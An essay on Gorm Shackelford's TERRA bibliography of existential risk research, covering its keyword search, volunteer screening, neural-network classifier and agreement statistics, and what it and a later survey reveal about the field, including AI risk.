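# Gorm Shackelford's living bibliography and evidence synthesis of existential risk research

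## Gorm Shackelford and the problem of too much research to read

Gorm Shackelford is an ecologist who specialises in evidence synthesis, which means gathering and combining research explicitly so that it can inform a decision. His main contribution to the study of catastrophic risk is The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography he developed at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Volunteers and a neural network sift new publications for it every month. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020), published in *Futures*, describes the project and its first ten months. Open Book Publishers later reprinted the paper in an anthology (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), with a note that CSER still maintains and updates TERRA.

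TERRA covers two kinds of risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the collapse of human civilization, and the definition does not require the collapse to be permanent. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of an event that kills roughly 10 million people or more. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people alive today, far short of extinction. The *Futures* paper uses "existential risks" as shorthand for both kinds, so the collection is considerably wider than its name suggests.

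### From farmland to catastrophic risk

Shackelford came to the subject from agriculture. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Biodiversity and ecosystem services* (Shackelford, 2014), he asked whether managing the wild habitat around farm fields could conserve both pollinators and the natural enemies of crop pests. Ecologists call the benefits these species provide to farmers "ecosystem services", and farmers lose some of them when they clear that habitat. He combined field and laboratory research on bees and wasps with mapping, literature review and meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies statistically. He concluded that habitat management might conserve pollinators and natural enemies in general, but perhaps not specific combinations of them, because particular species might respond in opposite ways to a change such as global warming.

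That gap between a general finding and a particular case is a recurring theme in his later work on methods. CSER's undated profile of him describes an online system for interactive meta-analysis that lets users filter the global evidence to find results that fit their local conditions.

At Cambridge he worked with the group around William Sutherland, a conservation biologist in the Department of Zoology, and with its Conservation Evidence project, which collects and summarises studies of whether conservation actions work. He reviewed the effects of farming practices on soil, water, crops and wildlife. He had no academic training in programming, but he increasingly built web applications for this kind of reviewing. With 16 others, he also co-wrote *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces* (Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, 2019), which describes the Conservation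 Evidence database.

By October 2017 he was a research associate at CSER. CSER's *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017) names him as the leader of TERRA and appeals for volunteers to help classify 8,590 papers. He had many collaborators on TERRA, and the *Futures* paper has 24 authors, with Shackelford first and Sutherland last.

The third institution in his career is the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC), also in Cambridge, which works closely with CSER. According to St Catharine's College's *Biosecurity*, BioRISC held its inaugural event at the Houses of Parliament on 16 July 2019. Its definition of biosecurity includes invasive species, natural outbreaks, accidental releases and the deliberate misuse of biology, so an ecologist fits in better there than the name might suggest. St Catharine's College credits Shackelford with pioneering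 machine-learning techniques for gathering evidence, which BioRISC hoped to apply to invasive species.

CSER's profile describes Shackelford's time at the centre in the past tense. It lists his post as postdoctoral research associate in the Department of Zoology, working with CSER, Conservation Evidence and BioRISC on managing invasive species. There appears to be no dated public record of a later post. The latest dated records of him are 2023 papers in Conservation Evidence's publication list, including a systematic map of cassava farming practices on which he is second author.

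### The synthesis gap

The problem TERRA addresses is older than the project and extends far beyond existential risk. Pullin, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Informing conservation decisions through evidence synthesis and communication*, put the world's output at about 2.5 million scientific articles a year, growing by 3 to 3.5% annually. At that rate, the yearly total doubles in 20 to 24 years, and no one's reading speed can keep up.

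Environmental scientists had long complained of a "research-implementation gap", meaning that managers and policymakers often fail to use what researchers have found. In *Software support for environmental evidence synthesis*, Westgate, Haddaway and colleagues (2018) argued that part of the problem arises earlier, when someone has to find, interpret and summarize the studies. This work had grown so large that they called the shortfall the "synthesis gap". They cited figures from medicine, where an average systematic review takes five people 67 weeks, or nearly 12,000 hours of work. Pullin and colleagues add that a decision may have to be made before a credible review is finished.

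Shackelford and colleagues adopted the term and applied it to existential risk. They reasoned that decisions based on a biased sample of the research can lead to deaths in medicine or the loss of species in wildlife conservation, and that the loss from existential risks could be far greater. Governments will also have to choose between interventions in the near future, whether or not anyone has reviewed the literature by then.

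A reviewer may not need to read every relevant study, although guidelines for systematic reviews typically require it. Westgate and colleagues point out that a single new study has sometimes changed the outcome of a medical review, but that no one knows how common such cases are. If they are rare, a quicker search that misses a few papers would often be good enough. Reviewers would still have reason to search in a way that other people can inspect, because readers who don't know how the papers were chosen can't tell which ones are likely to be missing.

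### Reviews, maps and living lists

An ordinary literature review depends on the judgement of its author, who may read widely or may cite whatever comes to hand. A systematic review seeks all the evidence on a question by a stated search and stated inclusion criteria, in order to limit bias. Pullin and colleagues lay out the steps:

- The reviewers settle the question, usually with the people who will use the answer.
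- They publish a peer-reviewed protocol before they start, which makes it harder to let the question drift.
- They search widely, including reports outside the journals, because journals publish some kinds of result more readily than others.
- They screen what they find against criteria fixed in advance.
- They appraise how far each remaining study can be trusted.
- They extract the data, combine the findings and report the whole process in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

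The Cochrane Collaboration established systematic reviews in medicine in the 1990s, and conservation scientists adopted the method in the early 2000s. Pullin and colleagues complain of a growing number of "fake" systematic reviews, which use the name but lack the comprehensiveness or transparency that the method requires.

A systematic review suits a narrow question, such as the effect of one drug on one disease. For a broad subject, researchers can first make a systematic map, which catalogues the studies and shows where they cluster and where they are missing. A map does not work out an overall answer.

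In subject-wide evidence synthesis, researchers collect the evidence on a whole subject once, sort it into topics, and then answer many narrower questions from that collection without a new search for each. Conservation Evidence works this way, and Shackelford applied its model to existential risk. Sutherland and Wordley (2018) explain in *A fresh approach to evidence synthesis* that conservation needed this method because most interventions have too few studies to support a meta-analysis for each species or genus. But someone who wants to help one kind of bird can still better judge whether a measure is likely to help by seeing how it has worked for birds in general.

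The project also has to reach people who do not read journals. In *The bear necessities*, the Vincent Wildlife Trust (VWT) says that conservation workers are hindered by lack of access to papers, off-putting jargon, uncertain results and lack of time. Conservation Evidence responds with free summaries in plain English.

TERRA is a living bibliography, a list of publications that its makers update through scheduled searches. It borrows the ideas of a wide search and a reusable collection from Conservation Evidence, but it only identifies relevant publications, whereas Conservation Evidence also summarises what each study found. Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge that screening is one task among many in a systematic review, and that their methods are only a partial solution to the synthesis gap.

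The conservation model may not fully transfer to existential risk. Conservationists can compare treated ponds with untreated ones and combine the results in a database, but no one can run such a trial on human extinction. The *Futures* paper allows for this by defining evidence as any information that could support a decision, including philosophical arguments. This definition suits the field, but it makes the later steps of a review harder to imagine, because there is no agreed way to combine an argument about the value of future lives with an estimate of the damage from a nuclear war.

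### Why existential risk is hard to review

Researchers of existential risk have too much to read, even though the integrated study of the subject dates only from the early 2000s. The *Futures* paper cites as landmarks a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a 2003 book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008. The dedicated centres are also recent. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 and CSER in 2012.

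But people who call themselves existential risk researchers write only a fraction of the relevant research. The rest comes from artificial intelligence, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy, where an author may analyse a global catastrophe without using the vocabulary of existential risk. Some of it is also old. Shackelford and colleagues cite a 1946 Los Alamos report as one of the earliest examples. It examined whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere.

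CSER's *Key concepts*, a short guide to TERRA, lists the small size of the field as one of the difficulties, along with the spread of disciplines and the long history. Size presumably matters because there are few people to do the reading. A large profession shares this work in medicine, while a handful of centres in this field face the output of several large sciences. Most of that output is irrelevant to them, but they have to look at a paper to find out.

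### Earlier bibliographies and what they lacked

Others had made lists before. In July 2011, shortly before GCRI was founded, Seth Baum, who later became a researcher there, compiled 115 entries on global catastrophic risk in *Bibliography* (Baum 2011). He used the term to mean the risk of events that would seriously damage or destroy civilization worldwide, without setting a minimum number of deaths. He wanted to bring together a scattered literature and to answer people who thought there was hardly any.

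The entries support his first point. They come from *Mind*, *The Lancet*, the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* and the online magazine *Slate*. Many concern the doomsday argument, which uses probabilistic reasoning to argue that humanity's end is closer than people would otherwise think. Baum kept to general discussions and left out most studies of a single risk, such as asteroids. He assumed he had missed things and asked readers to email him suggestions.

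The Global Challenges Bibliography, an appendix to Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report *Global Challenges: 12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilization*, covers publications up to 2013. Shackelford and colleagues considered it the most systematically collected list they knew of, and they based their own search on its keywords. Its compilers judged the literature on some individual risks, such as climate change, "too voluminous to catalogue". TERRA's developers cited this as one reason for searching for existential risk in general rather than for every paper on every hazard.

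They objected that this list, like those of GCRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the French *Bibliography of Collapse*, lacked a transparent search strategy with clearly stated inclusion criteria. Such a list shows what its compiler thought worth including, but a reader cannot repeat the search, update it by the same rules, or tell whether a missing paper was rejected or overlooked. Their paper does not mention Baum's 2011 list, and the objection only partly applies to it, because Baum explained what he meant by the risk and what he had left out, but not where or how he had looked.

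Search engines don't solve this problem because, according to TERRA's *About* page, their ranking methods are not open to scrutiny and two people who enter the same words may get different results.

The developers replaced the older practice with four principles from a 2018 article in *Nature* by Donnelly and colleagues. The same four appear in the Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences' *Principles for good evidence synthesis for policy*, a short set of guidelines from June 2018. TERRA applies them more narrowly than the guidelines do.

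| Principle | In the guidelines | In TERRA |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Describe the question, methods and sources; admit limits and uncertainties; declare interests | State the search strategy and the inclusion criteria |
| Rigour | Use the most comprehensive feasible evidence; minimise bias; obtain independent review | Have several people repeat the assessments; search broadly |
| Inclusiveness | Involve policymakers; consider many types of evidence; draw on a range of skills | Invite the research community to help with the screening |
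| Accessibility | Write in plain language; deliver in time; publish free online | Publish free online |

Some of the narrowing is due to the type of product, since a list of papers contains little text that could be put into plain language. On rigour, the developers concede that their search is not yet truly comprehensive. Inclusiveness has changed the most. The two academies wanted policymakers involved from framing the question to interpreting the findings, so that the result would be useful to them. TERRA let anyone who registered help with screening, which brings in more readers but gives the eventual users of the evidence no particular say in what the collection is for.

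## How the bibliography is built: searching, screening and prediction

To build TERRA, people run a keyword search and label the results. A neural network learns from those labels to predict which new publications are relevant, and people check its predictions. TERRA's About page calls this a "recommender system". At every stage, the developers had to choose, usually between missing relevant papers and wasting volunteers' time on irrelevant ones.

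### Searching one database

In 2017 the developers searched Scopus, Elsevier's database of academic publications, using the keywords behind the Global Challenges Bibliography. They compared the results with the entries in that older bibliography. If the search had missed an entry that was in Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every suitable keyword seemed too general. They were willing to miss a few papers they already knew about to keep the search manageable.

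Shackelford and colleagues' final search looks for 29 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords, from "global catastrophe" to "doom". It also looks for eight of the narrower terms in reference lists, so it can find a paper that cites work on existential risk even if the paper's abstract never mentions the subject. But the developers tuned the search against a single list, which stopped at 2013. The search could easily miss research that the list's compilers overlooked and that uses different vocabulary.

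Many of the search terms have other meanings. "Global collapse" also describes a cloud of gas falling in on itself, which is presumably why CSER's *All publications* includes a 2019 paper from the *Astrophysical Journal* on dense molecular clumps. "Survival of human" caused a much bigger problem, because medical researchers often write about the survival of human cells or organs. Haselwimmer (2020), in *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project*, plotted the abstracts on a map that places papers with similar wording close together. One region held 1,050 papers, mostly on cell biology, medicine and cancer, and none had a "relevant" label from two reviewers. At a minute per abstract, a volunteer would need more than 17 hours to reject them all.

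As a remedy, Haselwimmer tested a simple rule that removes a paper if it contains "survival of human" together with "cells", "apoptosis", "cancer" or "in vitro". The rule picked out 494 papers, and again none had been marked relevant by two reviewers. TERRA did not use such rules at the time, although according to the report they should be easy to add.

The developers searched only Scopus because it was the only database that gave them the programmatic access they needed for an automatic monthly search. Scopus concentrates on journal articles and leaves out many books, including Martin Rees's landmark *Our Final Century* (2003). The developers advised readers to use TERRA alongside other bibliographies, and they hoped to add Web of Science once it offered free and easy access.

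The omission matters when people use the list to measure the field. Jehn (2023) counted TERRA's papers by researcher and then added up the totals by organisation in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter objected that the results mostly reflected how researchers format and tag their work. The University of Louisville ranked as the fifth most productive organisation, while influential people who publish outside the journals did not appear. Jehn accepted that the list gives little information about research outside academia, but still thought it a good proxy for what people in the field consider part of it.

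By 2024 researchers could use OpenAlex, a fully open catalogue similar in scope to Scopus, instead of Scopus itself. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), including two of TERRA's developers, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, used it for *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched for only two phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", but included the full text where OpenAlex had it, and retrieved 3,437 documents. Even this narrower search produced false hits, including papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. A better database would give TERRA wider coverage, but someone would still have to sort the results.

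### Deciding what belongs

Volunteers sort the results by a fairly strict rule. A paper belongs in the bibliography if it is explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk, even if it uses neither phrase. In the developers' example, a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone belongs, but a paper on the geological evidence of a past impact does not.

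The criteria treat neighbouring subjects in the same way. A paper on climate change counts only if it is about catastrophic change on a global scale, and a paper on insurance only if it concerns loss of life in a global catastrophe. A paper on disaster management must be about a global disaster, so an international response to a regional one does not qualify. The criteria include philosophical work on the value of future lives but exclude studies of art, fiction and religion. They also include a common-sense test of whether the paper is really about such a risk, since many authors mention human survival only in passing.

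The rule keeps the list to a readable size but removes some of the evidence. For example, estimating the chance of a large asteroid impact requires the geological record of earlier ones. TERRA would lead a reader to papers that make the estimate, but the reader would have to find the underlying data through those papers' references or a separate search. In that respect, TERRA works better as a guide to a field of research than as a collection of evidence about each hazard.

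Volunteers also tag each relevant paper with the risks it discusses. CSER's methods page for TERRA defines fifteen categories of risk by the cause of extinction or collapse, and the project concentrates on ten of them.

| Group | In focus | Outside the focus |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological collapse | Climate change; ecosystem failure | Toxic pollution |
| Societal collapse | War or terrorism | Behaviour change; totalitarianism |
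| Technological collapse | Artificial intelligence; biotechnology; other science or technology; system failure | None |
| Non-anthropogenic risks | Biological disaster; cosmic disaster; geological disaster | Alien intelligence; simulation shutdown |

"System failure" means the breakdown of technology that civilization depends on, such as the electricity grid. "Behaviour change" would cover a collective decision to stop having children. "Simulation shutdown" means the end of the universe if it is a computer simulation.

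Sorting by cause settles many ambiguous cases. Nuclear winter goes under war, and a natural pandemic goes under biological disaster. Genetic engineering goes under biotechnology, but CSER puts biological weapons under war or terrorism. Papers can have more than one tag, so a study of lethal autonomous weapons might appear under both artificial intelligence and war.

The scheme is less convenient for someone who starts from a consequence, such as food shortages. These could follow a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, but they have no category of their own. Papers on broken supply chains belong under system failure, papers on the loss of soil fertility belong under ecosystem failure, and papers on crop failure after an eruption belong with other papers on eruptions. A researcher who wanted to know how to feed people after any of these disasters would have to search several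 categories. The developers acknowledge that other classifications may suit other purposes.

### The volunteers

Anyone could help screen publications. CSER advertised for volunteers on Facebook, Twitter and its own website, and at a conference workshop in Cambridge in April 2018. Shackelford and colleagues offered co-authorship of the *Futures* paper to everyone who assessed at least 500 publications by 31 August 2018. They cite a 2017 test by Mortensen and colleagues in which crowdsourcing cut the cost of screening by 88%. The offer was a sensible way to get through a tedious job, though it rewarded quantity regardless of how carefully people read.

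By that date the database held 12,635 records, and 51 people had together assessed 10,001 of them (79%). Of the assessed records, 2,313 (23%) were relevant according to at least one person. Nineteen people, eight of them from CSER, had each passed 500 assessments, so those nineteen must have contributed at least 9,500.

The web application shows titles and abstracts in random order, so if the volunteers stop partway, the papers they have assessed are still roughly a random sample of the whole. Since November 2017, volunteers have also received a monthly email with a request to assess recent publications that the classifier predicts to be relevant. These papers collect more assessments than older ones, which makes the sample less random.

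Volunteers could skip a paper if they were unsure about it, and the developers asked them to lean towards inclusion if they were ambivalent. One "relevant" vote puts a paper in the downloadable bibliography, even if other people reject it. The developers reasoned that a lack of expertise would then be unlikely to keep a relevant paper out. This rule also makes the list longer and lets in more mistakes. Haselwimmer found cancer research papers that a single reviewer had labelled as existential risk, apparently in error. In its later guide to the tool, CSER says that assessors can be too permissive, especially at first, because they do not want to exclude something that another person might find relevant. CSER has since clarified the criteria and removed some false positives by hand.

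TERRA ranks papers by their "relevant" votes minus their "irrelevant" votes, and breaks ties by the number of assessments. Readers who want a shorter list can start with the top-ranked papers. The developers see this ranking as only a starting point, and think a systematic reviewer would have to consider every paper with at least one "relevant" vote, because the volunteers often disagreed about what to include.

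### The classifier

The developers also use the volunteers' labels to train an artificial neural network. They excluded publications without abstracts and randomly split the rest, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They fed the network the first 200 words of each abstract (the average abstract length).

The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. A convolution layer produces these numbers from the word's relationship to the other words in the abstract, so "collapse" can count differently next to "civilization" than next to "molecular". A fully connected layer then combines the information from the whole abstract into a single probability that the paper is relevant.

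The classifier flags a paper if its probability of being relevant reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of relevant papers that the classifier finds, but lowers precision, the share of flagged papers that are relevant. The developers set three thresholds, aiming for recall of 50%, 75% and 95%, and let users choose among them.

They measured precision and recall on the test set, then applied the classifier to 2,758 records that nobody had yet assessed. The last two columns below are estimates. The first is the number of flagged papers multiplied by the precision, and the second is that product divided by the recall.

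| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers flagged | Relevant papers among them | Implied relevant papers in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 | 318 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 | 309 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 | 245 |

With the high-recall setting, volunteers would read 1,258 of the 2,758 abstracts (46%) and miss about 4% of the relevant papers. This 54% reduction in reading is within the range of 30 to 70% that Shackelford and colleagues quote from an earlier review of text mining. The reduction in hours would probably be smaller, because people can reject many irrelevant papers at a glance. With the low-recall setting, volunteers would read 9% of the abstracts but miss half the relevant papers.

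The last column is a check on these figures. All three rows describe the same 2,758 records, so they should imply the same number of relevant papers, but the numbers differ. If the true number is 318, the low-recall setting found about 38% of them instead of 50%. The recall and precision measured on the test set evidently apply only roughly to new records, as the developers warn.

As a check, the developers calculated that 11% of the papers assessed by at least two people had two or more "relevant" votes. The same share of 2,758 records would be 303 papers, which they noted was close to the 305 in the first row. But the match depends on how they defined a relevant paper. If they had counted every paper with at least one "relevant" vote, as the downloadable bibliography does, the share would have been 23% and the estimate more than 630.

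The test set may also have been rather small. The published decimals are consistent with a set containing as few as 146 relevant papers, of which the high-recall setting found 140. With a sample of that size, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. The volunteers' judgments alone determined which papers counted as relevant, so if the volunteers shared a blind spot, the network would have learned it and the test would not have revealed it.

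### Recommendations, rapid reviews and language models

The developers concluded that the classifier worked well as a recommendation engine. A reader who gets a monthly email loses little if it includes some irrelevant titles or leaves out a few good ones. The developers also thought the classifier was useful for rapid reviews, where timeliness matters more than completeness.

For a full systematic review, the developers thought the classifier might replace manual screening only if the reviewer could accept less than 100% recall. The 4% of relevant papers it misses might not be a random sample. Because the classifier learned from earlier abstracts, it seems most likely to miss papers that describe a new kind of risk or use unfamiliar language, which a reviewer of existential risk would particularly want to see.

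People check the papers that the classifier flags before any of them enter the bibliography. This catches false positives, but people save time by not reading the papers that the classifier rejects, so they may miss relevant ones.

Shackelford and colleagues did not expect machine learning to become steadily more important to the project. If enough people share the screening over enough years, they can read everything, and a classifier that misses papers is less useful. The researchers thought this would change only if a larger training set or a better algorithm improved both precision and recall.

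Large language models are the obvious candidates for such an improvement. CSER sees some evidence that they could provide it, but wrote in an undated guide that it "may be too soon" to adopt them for this purpose. One clear practical advantage is that a user can give a language model the inclusion criteria in words and revise them without relabelling everything, whereas TERRA's network learns the criteria only from thousands of labelled examples. A current model should handle the molecular clumps correctly and distinguish past asteroid impacts from the risk of future ones.

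The borderline papers would be a harder test, because the volunteers did not agree about them. If a model's label differed from a lone volunteer's, the model's might well be correct, and TERRA's existing labels could not show which was. A fair comparison would need a sample of abstracts that several experts had judged independently. It would also have to compare the two methods at the same precision, since a model can reach perfect recall by accepting every paper.

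### TERRA since 2018

The monthly search continued after the *Futures* paper. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* links to 17 selections of new papers, dated July 2019 to January 2021. They contain 128 entries, with as few as two in some months and 21 in September 2019. CSER chose these from a longer list of predictions and said that inclusion did not imply endorsement. According to its news index, CSER posted the collected list in May 2023.

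The project continued after that list ended. In the discussion of Jehn's forum post in August 2023, one participant described categorising papers from 2022. The reprint of Shackelford and colleagues' paper in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) invites readers to help train the algorithm. It also mentions that the database contributed to the research for another chapter of the book, "Financing Our Final Hour", by Luke Kemp and four co-authors.

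The database also contains publications from 2024. Two of them, the *Survival* article "Preventing Nuclear War" and a paper on social tipping points, appear in CSER's *All publications*. That listing also has older studies of hurricane damage to wood-frame buildings and soil erosion in a Chinese province. Neither older study appears to be about a global catastrophe, so the listing seems to include search results that do not meet TERRA's criteria.

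It is unclear whether the search still runs in late 2026. CSER says on the undated home page of *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* that it continues to add to the bibliography and that monthly updates run from June 2019 "to today", but the newest publications visible in the lists date from 2024.

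## What the bibliography shows about the field and about AI risk

The volunteers' votes are also evidence about the field. When volunteers apply the same criteria to the same abstract and disagree, the boundary of the field is probably unclear at that point.

### How far the volunteers agreed

By 31 August 2018, at least two people had assessed 5,961 of the records. At least one person thought 1,722 of these (29%) were relevant, but two or more people thought so for only 628 (11%). Each of the other 1,094 had only one supporter, so requiring two votes instead of one would shrink this part of the bibliography by almost two-thirds.

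Shackelford and colleagues scored how far assessors agreed on each paper. A paper scores 100% if all its assessors gave the same verdict and 50% if they split evenly. With two assessors, these are the only possible scores, so the minimum is 50%. The average was 56% for the 1,722 papers with at least one "relevant" vote, and 87% for all 5,961.

The 87% average agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the volunteers unanimously rejected 4,239 papers, each of which counts as 100%. Even if they had split evenly on every other paper, the average would have been about 86%. Many of the rejections must also have been easy, because the search had brought in so many papers on cancer and cell biology.

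The 56% is lower than it would be if exactly two people had assessed each paper, because 628 unanimous acceptances and 1,094 even splits would average 68%. Many papers must therefore have had three or more assessors who disagreed. The *Futures* paper explains the score only for unanimous and even votes, so it is unclear how a two-to-one vote counts.

The paper gives no agreement figure corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, and a rough calculation suggests why one would help. If two people had read each paper and each had marked 16% of them relevant at random, they would have jointly rejected 71% of the papers and had an agreement score of 87%, the same as the volunteers. But they would have chosen the same paper only about 146 times, whereas 628 papers got two or more "relevant" votes from the volunteers. Even with four random readers per paper, the number would be little more than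 200. So the volunteers weren't guessing, and they shared some idea of what the field is about, although the 87% score is poor evidence of it.

Shackelford and colleagues found the disagreement unsurprising in such a new and wide-ranging field. They noted that differences of opinion and differences in expertise could produce different types of disagreement, and left these for later work to explore. The distinction matters for improving the list, because training would help with mistakes but would not settle whether a collapse from which humanity recovers is the same kind of problem as extinction.

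### Agreement on each risk

Among the 1,722 papers, those on biotechnology had the highest agreement, at 74%, compared with an average of 56%. Agreement was also significantly above average for papers on artificial intelligence, climate change, biological disaster and cosmic disaster. It did not differ significantly from the average for papers on war or terrorism, system failure, ecosystem failure, geological disaster and other science or technology.

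Shackelford and colleagues suggest that the risks with high agreement may be more definitive of existential risk as a field. If so, they say, researchers should be careful not to marginalise the others. They add that these risks could also stand out because they are bigger, or because of the choice of volunteers, who were not a random sample of the world's existential risk researchers.

The size of a catastrophe alone does not explain the pattern well. Nuclear war is among the most obvious global catastrophes, yet papers on war did not stand out, while papers on cosmic disasters did. Part of the reason may be that the inclusion criteria require a paper to be explicitly about a global catastrophe. Researchers who study large asteroid impacts will often mention the global scale in the abstract, but those who write about terrorism or a failing electricity grid usually have a smaller event in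 mind, and the volunteer has to guess whether ten million deaths are at stake. If this explanation is right, the scores mostly measure how explicitly authors write about catastrophe.

For AI, the scores show only that volunteers in 2018 could tell comparatively well whether a paper was about catastrophic risk from AI. They are not evidence that AI is a greater danger than war, or that researchers have studied it more. Shackelford and colleagues chart the number of relevant papers on each risk, but their text does not discuss the ranking.

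### More papers and a smaller share of relevant ones

In 2013 Nick Bostrom suggested that there were fewer publications on human extinction than on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues reply that the literature on existential risk is large and growing exponentially. Both claims can be true, because TERRA covers much more than extinction and CSER did not compare the number of publications with the number on dung beetles.

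"Exponentially" is also too strong for the trend lines in the paper, which are quadratic. For the years 1978 to 2017, with *x* as the year and *y* as the number of publications, the equations are:

- all publications found: *y* = 0.393332*x*² − 1555.64*x* + 1,538,163
- relevant publications: *y* = 0.04247*x*² − 166.197714*x* + 162,574

Exponential growth means the same percentage increase every year. On the first curve, the yearly percentage increase falls from about 9% in 1998 to about 5% in 2017, although the number of extra papers keeps rising. The difference matters to a project that depends on volunteers, because a workload growing by 9% a year doubles in about eight years, while one growing by 5% takes about 14.

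The second curve rises much more slowly. In 1998 the first curve was rising by about 16 papers a year and the second by 3.5, so between a fifth and a quarter of the additional papers were relevant. By 2017 the curves were rising by 31 and 5 papers a year, so the relevant share had fallen to about one in six. The counts leave out any relevant papers among the 21% of records that nobody had yet screened. Because the web application showed papers in random order, this omission should affect the level of the counts more than their trend.

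Shackelford and colleagues found the falling share of relevant papers surprising and perhaps even more concerning than the growth, since volunteers have to read more papers to find each relevant one. They do not explain the decline, but the ambiguous search terms are a likely cause, because as medical research grows, so does the number of papers on "survival of human" cells. The number of relevant papers rose throughout the fitted period, so the falling share does not mean that interest in existential risk is declining.

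Shackelford and colleagues also noticed an apparent rapid rise in publications after 2000 and a rapid fall after 2010, which a smooth curve does not show. They again found this surprising and did not explain it.

### The concept map

Haselwimmer's 2020 map of the collection, which CSER still offers on the TERRA website, shows the subjects its papers cluster around. His software counts the words and phrases in each abstract and treats the counts as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. It then reduces that space to two dimensions and colours the groups. To label the groups, he added Wikipedia articles on subjects such as nuclear winter and had the software place them among the papers.

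One version of the map contains only papers that more than one reviewer had marked as existential risk. Its clusters seem well defined, and include artificial intelligence, climate change, insurance, a third world war, solar flares and asteroid impacts, and the ultimate fate of the universe. Papers on doomsday and world war are close together, while those on transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits, are more scattered. So there is a recognisable body of literature on war in TERRA, even though volunteers agreed no better than average about which war papers to include.

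Haselwimmer warns against reading too much into such clusters. Reducing the map to two dimensions can place unrelated papers close together, and the layout changed considerably when he added the Wikipedia articles. Very few of the papers around the "Pandemic" label were about infectious disease, and most seemed to be about disasters in cities. Papers on collapsing structures appeared near the "Societal collapse" label. The map is more useful for finding problems in the search than for measuring how much research each risk receives.

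### A second survey of the field

Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling to group the 3,437 documents from their two-phrase search of OpenAlex. In this technique, two papers are similar if their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less if many other papers also cite it, because otherwise a few famous works would link almost everything.

About half of the documents were not connected to the main network. The researchers removed these, along with weakly connected papers, very small clusters and clusters on other subjects, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Four clusters each cover a source of risk: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. Another covers ways to feed people after a global disaster. The rest deal with the field's founding texts (the "foundations" cluster), transhumanism, governance, how people reason about risk, and how to manage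 it.

More papers in the literature are about AI than any other topic, with climate change a close second. The AI cluster shares many references with the foundations cluster, probably because many of the field's early scholars were particularly interested in advanced AI.

Reference lists are an imperfect guide to subject matter. For example, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a general book on existential risk, ended up in the food security cluster. But unlike TERRA's tags, these categories come from the authors' own citations, so no one has to decide in advance what the risks are.

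Jehn and colleagues found that output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and report that TERRA's hand-tagged papers follow the same overall trend. This supports Shackelford's finding of growth but is hard to reconcile with the rapid fall after 2010. Their results can't confirm that the relevant share is falling, because they used a much narrower search and did not track the proportion of false hits over time. They also found a dip in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, and suspect that researchers had turned to COVID-19.

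Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues attribute this to its long history as a separate subject, whose researchers did not need the terms that Bostrom and others introduced in the 2000s. They contrast this with Boyd and Wilson's study of the United Nations digital library, where nuclear war accounted for 69% of the mentions of existential hazards. They were also struck by how little they found on ecosystem collapse. The *Futures* paper's warning about marginalised risks was therefore reasonable, since war and ecosystem failure did not stand out in TERRA's agreement scores and neither forms a cluster in the later survey. But the later result mostly shows which research communities use the field's vocabulary, so a policymaker who took it as a measure of neglect would badly underestimate the amount of work on nuclear war.

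TERRA's published results do not cover who writes the literature, but Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific are women. Jehn and colleagues note that many of the most prolific authors work at a few institutions, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field.

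### AI research that the searches miss

AI is prominent in both surveys, but they depend on academic catalogues. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers publish much of the technical work on artificial general intelligence elsewhere, for example on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. They cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who gathered AI research from various sources and found that only a small fraction of it appeared in traditional academic outlets.

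A paper can also be in the catalogue but be left out of the analysis. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether AI poses an existential risk was among the unconnected documents that Jehn and colleagues had to recover by hand. They attribute such cases mostly to unusual reference lists, and sometimes to lists that are wrong or missing in OpenAlex. The search also missed some of Jehn's own work. For example, it did not find a study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study never uses either search phrase.

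The vocabulary problem is probably worse for AI than for most risks, because the research has become more technical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the field through a list of notable events. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as safety research and became standard practice. The post's rough count of papers about it rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A researcher who improves this method has little reason to mention human extinction in a paper's abstract.

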